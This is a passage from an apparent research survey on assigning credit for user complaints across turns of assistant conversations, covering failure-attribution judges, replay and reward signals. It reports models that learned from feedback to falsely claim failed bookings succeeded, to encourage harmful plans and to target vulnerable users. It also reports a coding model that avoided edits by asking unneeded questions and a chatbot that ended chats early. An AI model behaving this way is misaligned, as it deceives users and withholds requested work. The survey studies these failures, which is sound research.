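where $\Delta$ is the log-probability of a token for the teacher minus its log-probability for the agent, $\text{sgn}(A)$ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the advantage, and clipping keeps the weight within fixed limits. If a token becomes 1.1 times as likely with hindsight, an advantage of +0.77 grows to about +0.85 at full strength, and one of −1.29 shrinks to about −1.17. The final reward therefore determines whether this adjustment encourages or discourages the action, and hindsight changes only by how much. The adjustment applies only to the action itself, not to the reasoning before it, and fades during training. SERL also adds a small term that pulls the agent's actions directly towards the teacher's.

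| Information given to the teacher | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate feedback on the action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Next observation | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Rest of the episode | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Immediate feedback and a successful episode | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| All of these except the next observation | 76.1% | 77.0% |

Giving the teacher more information often made the results worse. The rest of an episode contains the effects of many later actions, so the teacher may favour or reject an action because of something a later action caused. Immediate feedback, such as an error message, is easier to connect to one action, but it can be mistaken. In the spreadsheet conversation, the user replied "Great" right after the faulty merge.

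Li and colleagues also tried attaching the information to groups of similar situations instead of to every step. On WebShop, grouping raised the success rate for six kinds of information and lowered it for three, by at most 3.4 points either way. The choice of information mattered more than the grouping.

Training on hindsight without the final reward worked poorly. When it used only immediate feedback, the original form of SDPO, which Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted to user messages, scored 33.3% on ALFWorld and 0% on WebShop, where untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.8%. Learning a long task from immediate feedback alone is evidently a different problem from improving single answers using follow-up messages.

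### Knowing the outcome is different from causing it

The main objection to these methods is that prompting a model with the outcome doesn't estimate the hindsight probability. That probability is how often the assistant gave a reply in conversations that led to a certain outcome. The prompt instead produces the reply the model would give if it were told the outcome beforehand.

A reply's exact hindsight ratio can be above 1 even when prompting a model with the feedback gives a ratio below 1. Suppose the assistant answers the question about water with "YES" half the time and "YES, water is wet" the other half. Users thank it for every short answer and complain about every long one. All the conversations with a complaint contain the long answer, so its exact hindsight ratio for a complaint is $1/0.5 = 2$. But a model prompted with the complaint is less likely to give the long answer, because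 it treats the complaint as an instruction.

This reversal is useful for SDPO because Kleine Buening and colleagues use the log-ratio as the advantage, which should be negative for a reply that drew a complaint. But to argue that SDPO maximizes the user's hidden preferences, they assume that the prompted model behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule exactly, an assumption they call "clearly idealized". In the example, exact probabilities would give the long answer an advantage of $\log 2$ after a complaint and the short answer the same advantage after thanks. In general, the exact log-ratio, averaged over a user's possible messages, can't be negative for any reply. This average measures how much the reply affects what the user says next, not whether the user likes the reply. SDPO's benefits must therefore come from the model's ability to improve an answer after reading feedback.

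That ability can produce the wrong criticism. If the prompt for turn 2 of the spreadsheet conversation includes "Great, now add a chart," the model may add a chart to its answer. It then assigns a lower probability to ending the reply after the merge, so training penalizes the assistant for not anticipating the next request. The message doesn't mention the missing rows, so training may not penalize the real error. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found a related problem when models imitated replies written with knowledge of later feedback.

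With a more informative message, the same approach could work much better than the adjacency assumption. If the prompt for turn 2 included the later discovery that the merge dropped rows, the model would probably write a merge that kept every customer. The faulty merge would become less likely, while the probabilities of the chart and formatting in turns 3 and 4 might hardly change. A complaint about a lost afternoon wouldn't provide enough information to single out the merge. None of the experiments above tests late complaints from users, since SDPO uses only the next message and the other methods use simulated tasks.

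A conversation's outcome can also depend on luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes credit assignment as separating an action's effect from those of external factors and later actions. The exact hindsight ratio does this by averaging over many possible conversations, provided the history contains everything that influenced both the reply and the outcome. A prompted model is given only one ending, which may have resulted from a later mistake. Chakrabarti and Indurthi therefore describe their weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

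An agent can sometimes check a suspected mistake by trying again. In TreeHCA, Mukherjee and colleagues measure how much each turn changes the model's probability of giving the known correct answer. They return to the turns that lowered it most, sample alternatives, and continue some of them to the end, favouring the promising ones. They then assign credit based on the final answers, correcting for that preference. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, Qwen3-4B answered 51.8% correctly with this method, compared with 49.0% when the turns to revisit were chosen at random and 47.5% with ordinary rollouts. Each figure comes from one training run. The method requires a correct answer in advance and an environment that the agent can restart.

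## Finding the turn that caused a late complaint

A direct way to trace a late complaint is to give a language model, called the judge, the whole conversation and the complaint, and prompt it to identify the responsible turn. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. The judge selects a single turn, so a developer could penalize only that one. In LLM-GELI, by contrast, o3-mini distributed a score over all the turns.

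Most research on failure attribution uses logs from groups of AI agents working together, such as a planner that sends instructions to a web-browsing agent. The researchers know the correct answer to each task, so they can tell for certain when the agents failed. A user's complaint is weaker evidence that the assistant did something wrong.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define what the judge should look for. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the log $\tau$ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same log with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow correctly from it. A mistake is a *decisive error* if correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

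$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}.$$

In the spreadsheet conversation, the decisive error is the faulty merge in turn 2. A reviewer might also fault turn 4, where the assistant could have spared the user some trouble by checking the total while formatting the report, but the merge came earlier.

This definition is counterfactual because it depends on a conversation that never took place. The log shows that the merge dropped rows and that the total was low, but not that a correct merge would have satisfied the user. The annotators who labelled the decisive errors for Zhang and colleagues worked from the logs, so their labels are careful estimates of what would have happened.

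A decisive error also differs from a turn with strongly negative credit. Credit averages over the ways the policy would continue, including the later mistakes it tends to make, while the definition of a decisive error assumes that the later steps go well. If the assistant would usually have ruined the report in turn 4 anyway, correcting the merge would barely raise the expected rating, but the merge would still be a decisive error.

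Some complaints have no decisive error. A customer may object to a correct refusal, or give a bad rating because the task was impossible. In these cases, a judge that has to name a turn would pick one that didn't cause the complaint through any mistake, so a developer tracing complaints should let it answer "none".

### Three ways to search

Zhang and colleagues compare three procedures. In *all-at-once*, the judge reads the entire log and names the step with the mistake in a single answer. In *step-by-step*, the judge receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it decides contains a mistake. In *binary search*, the judge reads the log, decides which half contains the mistake, and repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

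Long logs make the last two procedures less reliable. If a step-by-step judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless steps, it has a 30% chance of reaching step 40 without a false alarm. Binary search needs six decisions for 64 steps, and if each is right 85% of the time, all six are right only 38% of the time.

Binary search also throws away evidence. In the spreadsheet conversation, a judge that correctly chose turns 1 to 3 would no longer have turn 5, in which the assistant explains that the merge dropped rows. Repeating the complaint in every prompt would help only if the complaint mentioned the missing rows.

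### How often judges find the right step

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedures on their Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems. A program assembled most of the systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and have as many as 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the decisive errors.

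The table shows how often GPT-4o named the exact step, with and without the correct answer to the task in its prompt:

| Procedure | Short logs, with answer | Short logs, without | Long logs, with answer | Long logs, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

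On the short logs, reading everything at once found the exact step less often than guessing did. It was better at finding the rough location on the long logs, where its answer was within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for going step by step. It also named the responsible agent correctly more than half the time. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three procedures almost never found the exact step.

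These 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were partly due to a weak prompt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines. With the correct answer in the prompt, these changes raised GPT-4o's all-at-once accuracy on the long logs from 6% to 24%.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Across all 184 logs, these models found the exact step 15–18% of the time with the all-at-once method, 22–27% with step-by-step, and 32–38% with binary search. The paper's own method, also called DeFA, found it 49–53% of the time, compared with 39–44% for each model's best alternative method.

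DeFA first maps how the steps depend on one another, for example when a calculation uses a number from an earlier search. It then lists the steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected later. For a long log, the model works on one segment at a time, with summaries of the others. Finally, it compares the suspected steps and tries to identify which one, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

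In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, so the final count at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the error, as the annotators had. Finding the cause of a late complaint requires the same kind of tracing, from the wrong total back to the faulty comparison. DeFA's advantage over the all-at-once procedure is mostly in finding the exact step. It came within three steps of the labelled error 69–72% of the time, compared with 61–73% for the all-at-once procedure.

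Stronger models do fairly well with simple prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results for finding the exact step:

| Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
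| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. If those are the sizes, the two Opus models' results differ by one long log, and the table is weak evidence of which model is best.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of small open models. On the short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time when prompted, but a probe on its activations found the step 48% of the time. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. The gap could also arise because the probe learned from labelled examples what a labelled step tends to look like, while the prompted model had no such training.

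A judge that is right half the time could still provide a useful training signal. If it blames the faulty turn in half of all six-turn conversations and spreads its wrong answers evenly across the other five, the faulty turn gets 50% of the penalties and each other turn gets 10%. Zhang and colleagues found some support for averaging. Over the long logs, all three procedures correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though many of their individual answers were wrong. However, averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, such as a tendency to blame the reply that admits a mistake.

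### From agent logs to conversations

Each log in Who&When starts from one user request, so in a chat, the whole log would count as a single turn. Tracing a complaint to a turn is easier in one respect, because the judge doesn't need to find the exact tool call within it. But a conversation also contains the user's later messages, and the judge has to consider whether the problem began with one that changed the goal, supplied wrong information or left the request ambiguous.

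Complaints also vary in how much information they contain. "Why is the total so low?" gives the judge much more to trace than "I lost an afternoon." A specific complaint like the first is similar to the correct answer provided in Who&When, which raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy from 15% to 26% on the short logs but didn't help on the long ones. Such a complaint may therefore be useful in a short conversation but insufficient in a long one.

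*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to ordinary dialogue. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which contains a single flawed reply. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the round with the flaw, and the type of flaw. The seven types include contradicting an earlier reply, forgetting an instruction, inventing an answer, and failing to ask for clarification. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and checked them, and 652 of the 1,200 pairs remained after filtering.

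Tang and colleagues give each judge a rating $J$ and each pair a difficulty rating $D$, both on the Elo scale used in chess. The estimated chance of a fully correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-J)/400}}.$$

Among 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959. Claude Opus 4.7 had 1510, and the weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, had 762. The hardest flaw to identify was failing to ask for clarification, with a median difficulty of 1525. For a pair of that difficulty, the formula gives a 92% chance of a fully correct answer for Gemini, 48% for Opus 4.7, and about 1% for gpt-oss-20b. Invented answers were much easier, with a median of 849, and both Gemini and Opus 4.7 would identify a typical one at least 97% of the time. The faulty merge resembles the hard case, because the assistant chose one interpretation of the request without asking.

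The results depended partly on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, it rose from eleventh to third among the judges, and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed.

RankJudge tests whether a judge can recognize a bad reply, which is only part of tracing a complaint. The simulated user doesn't complain, and the generator keeps every other reply free of flaws, so a mistake never damages later work. The judge also compares the flawed conversation with a better one, which a developer with a single log can't do. In a smaller test, Tang and colleagues had the judges score one conversation at a time from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawed conversations more than 4 points lower than the good ones, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

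### When several turns could be responsible

Accuracy is calculated as if each failure had one correct label. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In 9 of the 14, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In 5, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly. In 7, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

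Uncertain labels explain only part of the judges' poor performance. On the 14 logs with uncertain labels, GPT-4o matched the label 24% of the time and GPT-5 matched it 7% of the time. On the other 15, GPT-4o matched it 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%.

Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this disagreement in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently read 289 failed logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16% were marked by all three experts, 28% by two, and 56% by only one. Experts can disagree because they have different but reasonable expectations about how to do the task. One may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a plan that starts with writing code.

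Reviewers could disagree about the spreadsheet conversation in the same way. One who thinks the assistant should have asked what to do with unmatched customers could blame turn 1, where it asked only about the column. Another might think a merge should keep every customer by default and blame turn 2.

These figures may exaggerate the disagreement about the main cause, because experts who agree on the worst mistake can still differ on the smaller ones. In and colleagues ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often the judge named them, and scored how well this ranking matched the experts' ranking (1 is a perfect match). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining one run each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

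In and colleagues attribute the poor results on earlier benchmarks to the single-label format rather than the models' abilities. GPT-5's mistakes on the clear cases suggest that both contributed. A developer could still express uncertainty by running the judge several times. If the judge named turn 2 in 7 of 10 answers and turn 5 in the other 3, the developer could split the penalty 70 to 30. But this split would measure agreement among the judge's answers, not how much each turn changed the outcome.

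### Labels that a judge can guess

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by planting an error at a known step, but the planting may leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) checked three benchmarks for such traces. One of them, Who&When Pro, adds an instruction that makes an agent err at one step, then lets the run continue. In the logs of one agent, which plays a text-based game, the steps after the planted error contain no written reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 logs.

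The wording of a step also revealed whether it contained the error. A simple word-based classifier found the error in all 311 logs, though it scored each step separately, without knowing the task or the other steps. In another agent system, it found 95% of the errors. GPT-4.1, which read the full logs, found only 59% of the errors in the text game.

Xu and Gao then trained two small models as judges on the text-game labels. The judges' accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but it fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the planted error. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. The trained judges had learned where the reasoning usually stopped, which would not help trace a real complaint.

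Planted errors can also make the wrong method look better. Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both found 82 of its 163 errors, but they succeeded on different kinds:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted. A developer tracing complaints needs good performance on natural errors, where GPT-4.1 has a lead that the overall score doesn't reflect.

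The audit also affects how to read DeFA's accuracy of 76–80% at finding the exact step in 300 text logs from Who&When Pro. There is no sign that DeFA exploited where the reasoning stopped, since Deng and colleagues didn't train it on the labels and the untrained judges in the audit made little use of that cue. But planted errors may be easier to spot, so DeFA's 49–53% on Who&When, where the agents made the mistakes themselves, is probably a better guide to real failures. RankJudge also uses planted flaws, but the audit didn't cover it.

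In one experiment that didn't depend on labels, Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns lessons from past tasks into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual analysis. This shows the diagnoses were useful, though a diagnosis can contain helpful advice even if it names the wrong step.

### Correcting the turn and trying again

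A developer can test a judge's answer by *replay*, which means correcting the suspected turn and continuing the conversation from there. If the failure disappears, the correction was enough to prevent it.

Ma and colleagues automated this in four stages:

1. A language model divides the failed log into separate attempts at the task, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
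3. It writes a correction, either a clearer instruction to an agent or a revised plan.
4. The system restores the state just before that step, applies the correction, and runs the agents from there three times.

The result supports the suspicion if at least two of the three runs succeed. It refutes the suspicion if at least two runs carry out the correction properly but make little progress. If those runs make more progress but fewer than two succeed, the result partly supports the suspicion. The remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the correction.

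Published logs don't contain enough information to restore the agents' state, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again and collected new failures. GPT-4o powered both the agents and the diagnosis:

| Source of tasks | Attempts corrected | Successful runs | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
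| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On mathematics problems, with a different agent system, 49% of the corrected runs succeeded.

Replay showed that some of the judge's claims were false. In one case, the judge claimed that the browsing agent had failed to find a file, although the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file changed nothing, which refuted the claim. Another case was inconclusive because the correction told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, and the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved how the agent handled PDFs, corrected runs could solve three of the previously inconclusive tasks.

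Where the correction entered the log also mattered. Ma and colleagues had a model criticize and revise the final answer, and separately added feedback at the end and let the agents continue for another round. Neither method solved any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. By then, the agents had often gone far off course.

A successful replay shows that a correction at that point could prevent the failure, but it doesn't prove that the original step was the only cause or the earliest one. Ma and colleagues found failed tasks that any one of several corrections could fix. In the spreadsheet conversation, telling the assistant to check the total in turn 4 might work as well as correcting the merge in turn 2. To find the decisive error, the developer would also have to test the earlier suspect steps.

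Language models also behave differently each time, so some failed tasks would succeed on a second try without any correction. Keeping the original turn and generating new continuations from it would show how much of the improvement came from the correction.

### Replaying a conversation with an unhappy user

Ma and colleagues mention a thumbs-down with a written comment as one reason to debug an agent, but they tested replay only on tasks with known answers. To replay an unhappy user's conversation, the developer would also need someone to continue it and a way to tell whether the complaint would return.

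The developer can reuse the logged messages for part of the replay. After a correct merge in turn 2, "Great, now add a chart" and the request for a tidier report still make sense, but the question about the low total doesn't. From that point on, a simulated user has to take over, with the original user's goal and a realistic chance of noticing errors. The developer also needs the original files and tool results, since a correct merge can't be tested without the two spreadsheets.

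The simulation should first reproduce the complaint when the conversation is replayed unchanged. If simulated users complain in only 3 of 10 replays with the faulty merge, they are probably missing what upset the real user. Suppose they instead complain in 9 of 10 replays with the faulty merge and in 2 of 10 with a correct one. The difference of 0.7 is more than four times its standard error of about 0.16, so a few runs are enough to detect a large effect. Replay also needs to test only the turns the judge flags, so it can take much less compute than sampling continuations after every turn for training.

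Sometimes the developer can replace the user's displeasure with a factual check. For the question about the low total, a program could test whether the report includes every customer from both files. The result would then not depend on how a simulated user reacts, provided the real user did want every customer. Complaints about tone can't be checked this way, and complaints about lost time are difficult to reproduce because a simulated user doesn't spend an afternoon relying on the wrong total before asking about it.

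## Which behaviours misattribution rewards and penalizes

Each method scores the spreadsheet conversation differently, so training on each method's scores would change the assistant's behaviour differently. The table compares four methods' scores with the turns' true advantages. The true advantages and the critic's scores are invented for illustration. Broadcasting counts the "Bad" rating as −1, and the last column assumes that the judge answers correctly, though current judges often don't. The columns use different scales, so only the signs are comparable.

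| Turn | What the assistant did | True advantage (invented) | Broadcasting | Next message | Transcript-only critic (invented) | Judge with the whole log |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Asked which column identifies a customer | +0.05 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrote the faulty merge | −0.40 | −1 | +1 | +0.05 | −1 |
| 3 | Added the chart | 0.00 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | Formatted the report | 0.00 | −1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0 |
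| 5 | Found and admitted the error | +0.10 | −1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | Supplied a correct script | +0.10 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

Broadcasting and the next-message rule give the same scores as in the earlier sections. The critic predicts a 70% chance of a good rating at the start and 75% after "Great". Its prediction falls to 35% when the user asks about the low total, to 25% after the admission, and to 0% with the "Bad" rating. The formatting in turn 4 therefore gets the largest penalty.

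Only the judge singles out turn 2, and it relies on turn 5, where the assistant explained that the merge had dropped rows. If the assistant had insisted that the total was right, the judge would have had to work out from the script that rows were missing and guess that the user wanted them. If training on the other scores made such admissions rarer, later complaints would be harder to trace to the turns that caused them.

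Scoring errors do harm mainly when they recur in the same direction across conversations. Repairs and admissions of error happen only after something has gone wrong, so they tend to appear near complaints and in low-rated sessions. Comparing several replies to the same conversation history would remove this disadvantage, but deployment logs contain only one reply to each history.

Misattribution is therefore most likely to wrongly penalize admitting an error, repairing it, asking a clarifying question and correctly refusing a request, although the example doesn't include a refusal. It may wrongly reward early mistakes in sessions that end well, and final turns that please the user. The evidence for these predictions varies a great deal.

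### Wrong attribution and wrong signal

A developer can assign credit perfectly and still train bad behaviour if the score itself is a poor measure of what helped the user. Let $A_R$ be a reply's true advantage when the outcome is the user's rating, $A_U$ its advantage when the outcome is the actual benefit to the user, measured on the same scale, and $\hat{A}$ the estimate used in training. The total error is

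$$\hat{A} - A_U = (\hat{A} - A_R) + (A_R - A_U).$$

The first bracket is *wrong attribution*, an error in estimating the reply's effect on the rating, and it is the only one that better credit assignment can reduce. The second is *wrong signal*, where the rating is an inaccurate measure of the benefit. This happens when a user likes something harmful or rates the conversation before learning how the work turned out.

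Both errors can penalize the admission in turn 5. In the earlier critic example, 40% of users gave a good rating after an honest admission, and 20% did after discovering that a reassurance was false. Suppose 70% of reassured users give a good rating if they don't discover the missing rows before rating. If more than 60% of reassured users discover the rows in time, honesty gets the better average rating, and a method that penalizes it has made an attribution error. If fewer than 60% do, the false reassurance gets the better average rating, and a method that assigned credit perfectly would train the assistant to lie.

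Conversations with only one assistant turn help to distinguish the two errors. The rating cannot be credited to the wrong turn, so if training on these conversations reliably produces harmful behaviour, the signal is the likely cause.

### Pleasing last turns

The clearest sign of misattribution with real users comes from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart emojis as feedback, which people can attach to a reply and which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They chose hearts partly because hearts best predicted whether people kept using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

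They trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart given up to ten turns of history. Then they trained versions of Llama 3 70B on three rewards: helpfulness with a weight of 0.7, safety with 0.3, and predicted hearts with 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
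|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from the live test. The model trained with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model kept saying goodbye. Even the model trained with the lower weight once answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

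Han and colleagues found that people often use a heart to close a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The results fit two explanations. One is misattribution, where a user enjoys the whole conversation but puts the heart on its last message, so the reward model learns to score the goodbye highly instead of the help that came before it. The other is that people may like warm goodbyes, in which case the heart is on the right reply but is a poor measure of how useful that reply was.

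The increase in hearts may also overstate how much happier users were, because the rate counts hearts per prompt. If a conversation has ten prompts and a 1% chance of ending with a heart, the rate is 0.1%. If the assistant's goodbyes shorten it to eight prompts and the chance stays the same, the rate rises by 25% even though no more users give hearts. Counting hearts per conversation would help rule this out. Not all of the change came from goodbyes, since the replies also became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

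The smaller gain is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval assumes that every prompt is independent, so it should be wider if the same people sent many of them.

A session rating could produce the same bias if users give the last turn more weight, as some of the rating studies found. This is an inference, because the experiment used reactions to individual messages.

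### Refusals

Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely heart refusals. Removing unsafe examples from the training data with a small classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts.

When a user gives a low score because they dislike a correct refusal, the problem is mainly a wrong signal, since the score falls on the right turn. Misattribution could add to the problem when the user rates the whole session badly for some other reason and the correct refusal is penalized too, though this is an inference.

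How an assistant refuses affects the rating. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared people's satisfaction with genuine answers, invented answers and refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, though average satisfaction across all responses stayed slightly below that of people who encountered no refusals. The study didn't train a model on these ratings, but they suggest that such training would favour explained refusals over bare ones and might still favour answering over both.

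### Clarifying questions

Training can make an assistant ask more or fewer questions. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies as the baseline. But the count included offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop isn't good evidence that the model stopped asking for information it needed.

The opposite happened at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from live user interactions. The full cycle, from collecting interactions to testing an updated model, can take about five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a correction,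 the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the trend during monitoring and changed the reward.

This is closer to wrong attribution than to a wrong signal, because the user still needed the edit but the reward didn't penalize the turn that delayed it. It is also a counterexample to the prediction from the spreadsheet table that a necessary question receives a penalty or no reward.

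Evaluation designers face a similar trade-off. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which tests how models handle ambiguous requests, gives simulated users a dissatisfaction score that includes a penalty for irrelevant questions. A constant penalty would push models towards making assumptions, so the formula divides it by $\kappa^m$, where $m$ is the number of relevant preferences the user hasn't yet revealed and $\kappa$ is between 2 and 3. With $\kappa = 2$ and three preferences unrevealed, the penalty for an irrelevant question is an eighth of its full value. This allows more questions early on, when more preferences are unrevealed. The argument is about scoring and doesn't show what training does.

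No experiment described here isolates the effect of misattribution on useful clarifying questions. The prediction that broadcasting discourages them is an inference.

### Admitting errors

Experiments show that training on user feedback can teach a model to hide failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see, such as a failed database connection. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give negative feedback.

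After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if it had never called the tool.

The simulated user's feelings about each reply were scored from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged these scores over each conversation. They used the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as positive examples for KTO and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as negative examples, giving every reply in a conversation the same label. This is a form of broadcasting, but the main problem was the signal, because the admission actually lowered the user's rating and the lie raised it.

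Two of the other settings support this interpretation. Their conversations each contained only one assistant reply, so the results cannot come from rewarding the wrong turn. In one setting, users asked for approval of harmful plans, such as gambling or taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those plans. In the other, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

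The harmful behaviour could also be selective. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved normally with the others. Removing that information didn't prevent the problem. In another version, half of the users rewarded harmful replies, but both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful replies and in 20% of conversations with the others.

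Better credit assignment could make such manipulation worse. In a fourth setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they had a good experience and rated the assistant's later replies more highly. The model could benefit from this only if its earlier advice received credit for the later ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase compared with one or two turns. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve.

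The experiments used simulated users with exaggerated weaknesses and a booking tool that failed far more often than a real one would. They show that a model can learn from this kind of feedback to conceal errors, but not how often real users would teach it to. They also don't show the attribution error in the spreadsheet example, where the user learns the truth and a critic penalizes the turn that revealed it, so that part of the prediction is still an inference.

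### Repairs and early mistakes

The evidence on repairs is indirect. Shifted and reversed reactions lowered task success in FACA's experiments, which suggests that misplaced credit can matter, but the experiments did not measure whether the assistant continued to repair its mistakes. A direct test could give differently trained assistants a spreadsheet containing an error they had made earlier, then count how often they fixed and reported it.

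Broadcasting a session's score to every turn rewards early mistakes in successful sessions, as the worked example shows, but enough data and centred scores would still make such mistakes less likely. The next-message rule has a more persistent problem if users regularly praise a faulty merge before checking it, because more data would only repeat the wrong label.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) links training on failures mistaken for successes to worse outcomes. Small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 new tasks a day, trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted, and were tested on separate tasks. Across 97 two-week runs on WebShop, those with a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end worse (the share's rank correlation with the outcome was −0.81). The runs also differed in other ways, such as which judge they used,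 so the correlation doesn't prove that the accepted failures caused the decline. Each label covered a whole attempt, so this is evidence about accepting failures in general, not about early mistakes within a successful conversation.

### Ratings given before the result is known

Users can give honest feedback on the right turn and still be wrong about its value. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether waiting for the result improves the feedback. Their chatbot advised people who were shopping, choosing a restaurant or selecting a course. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

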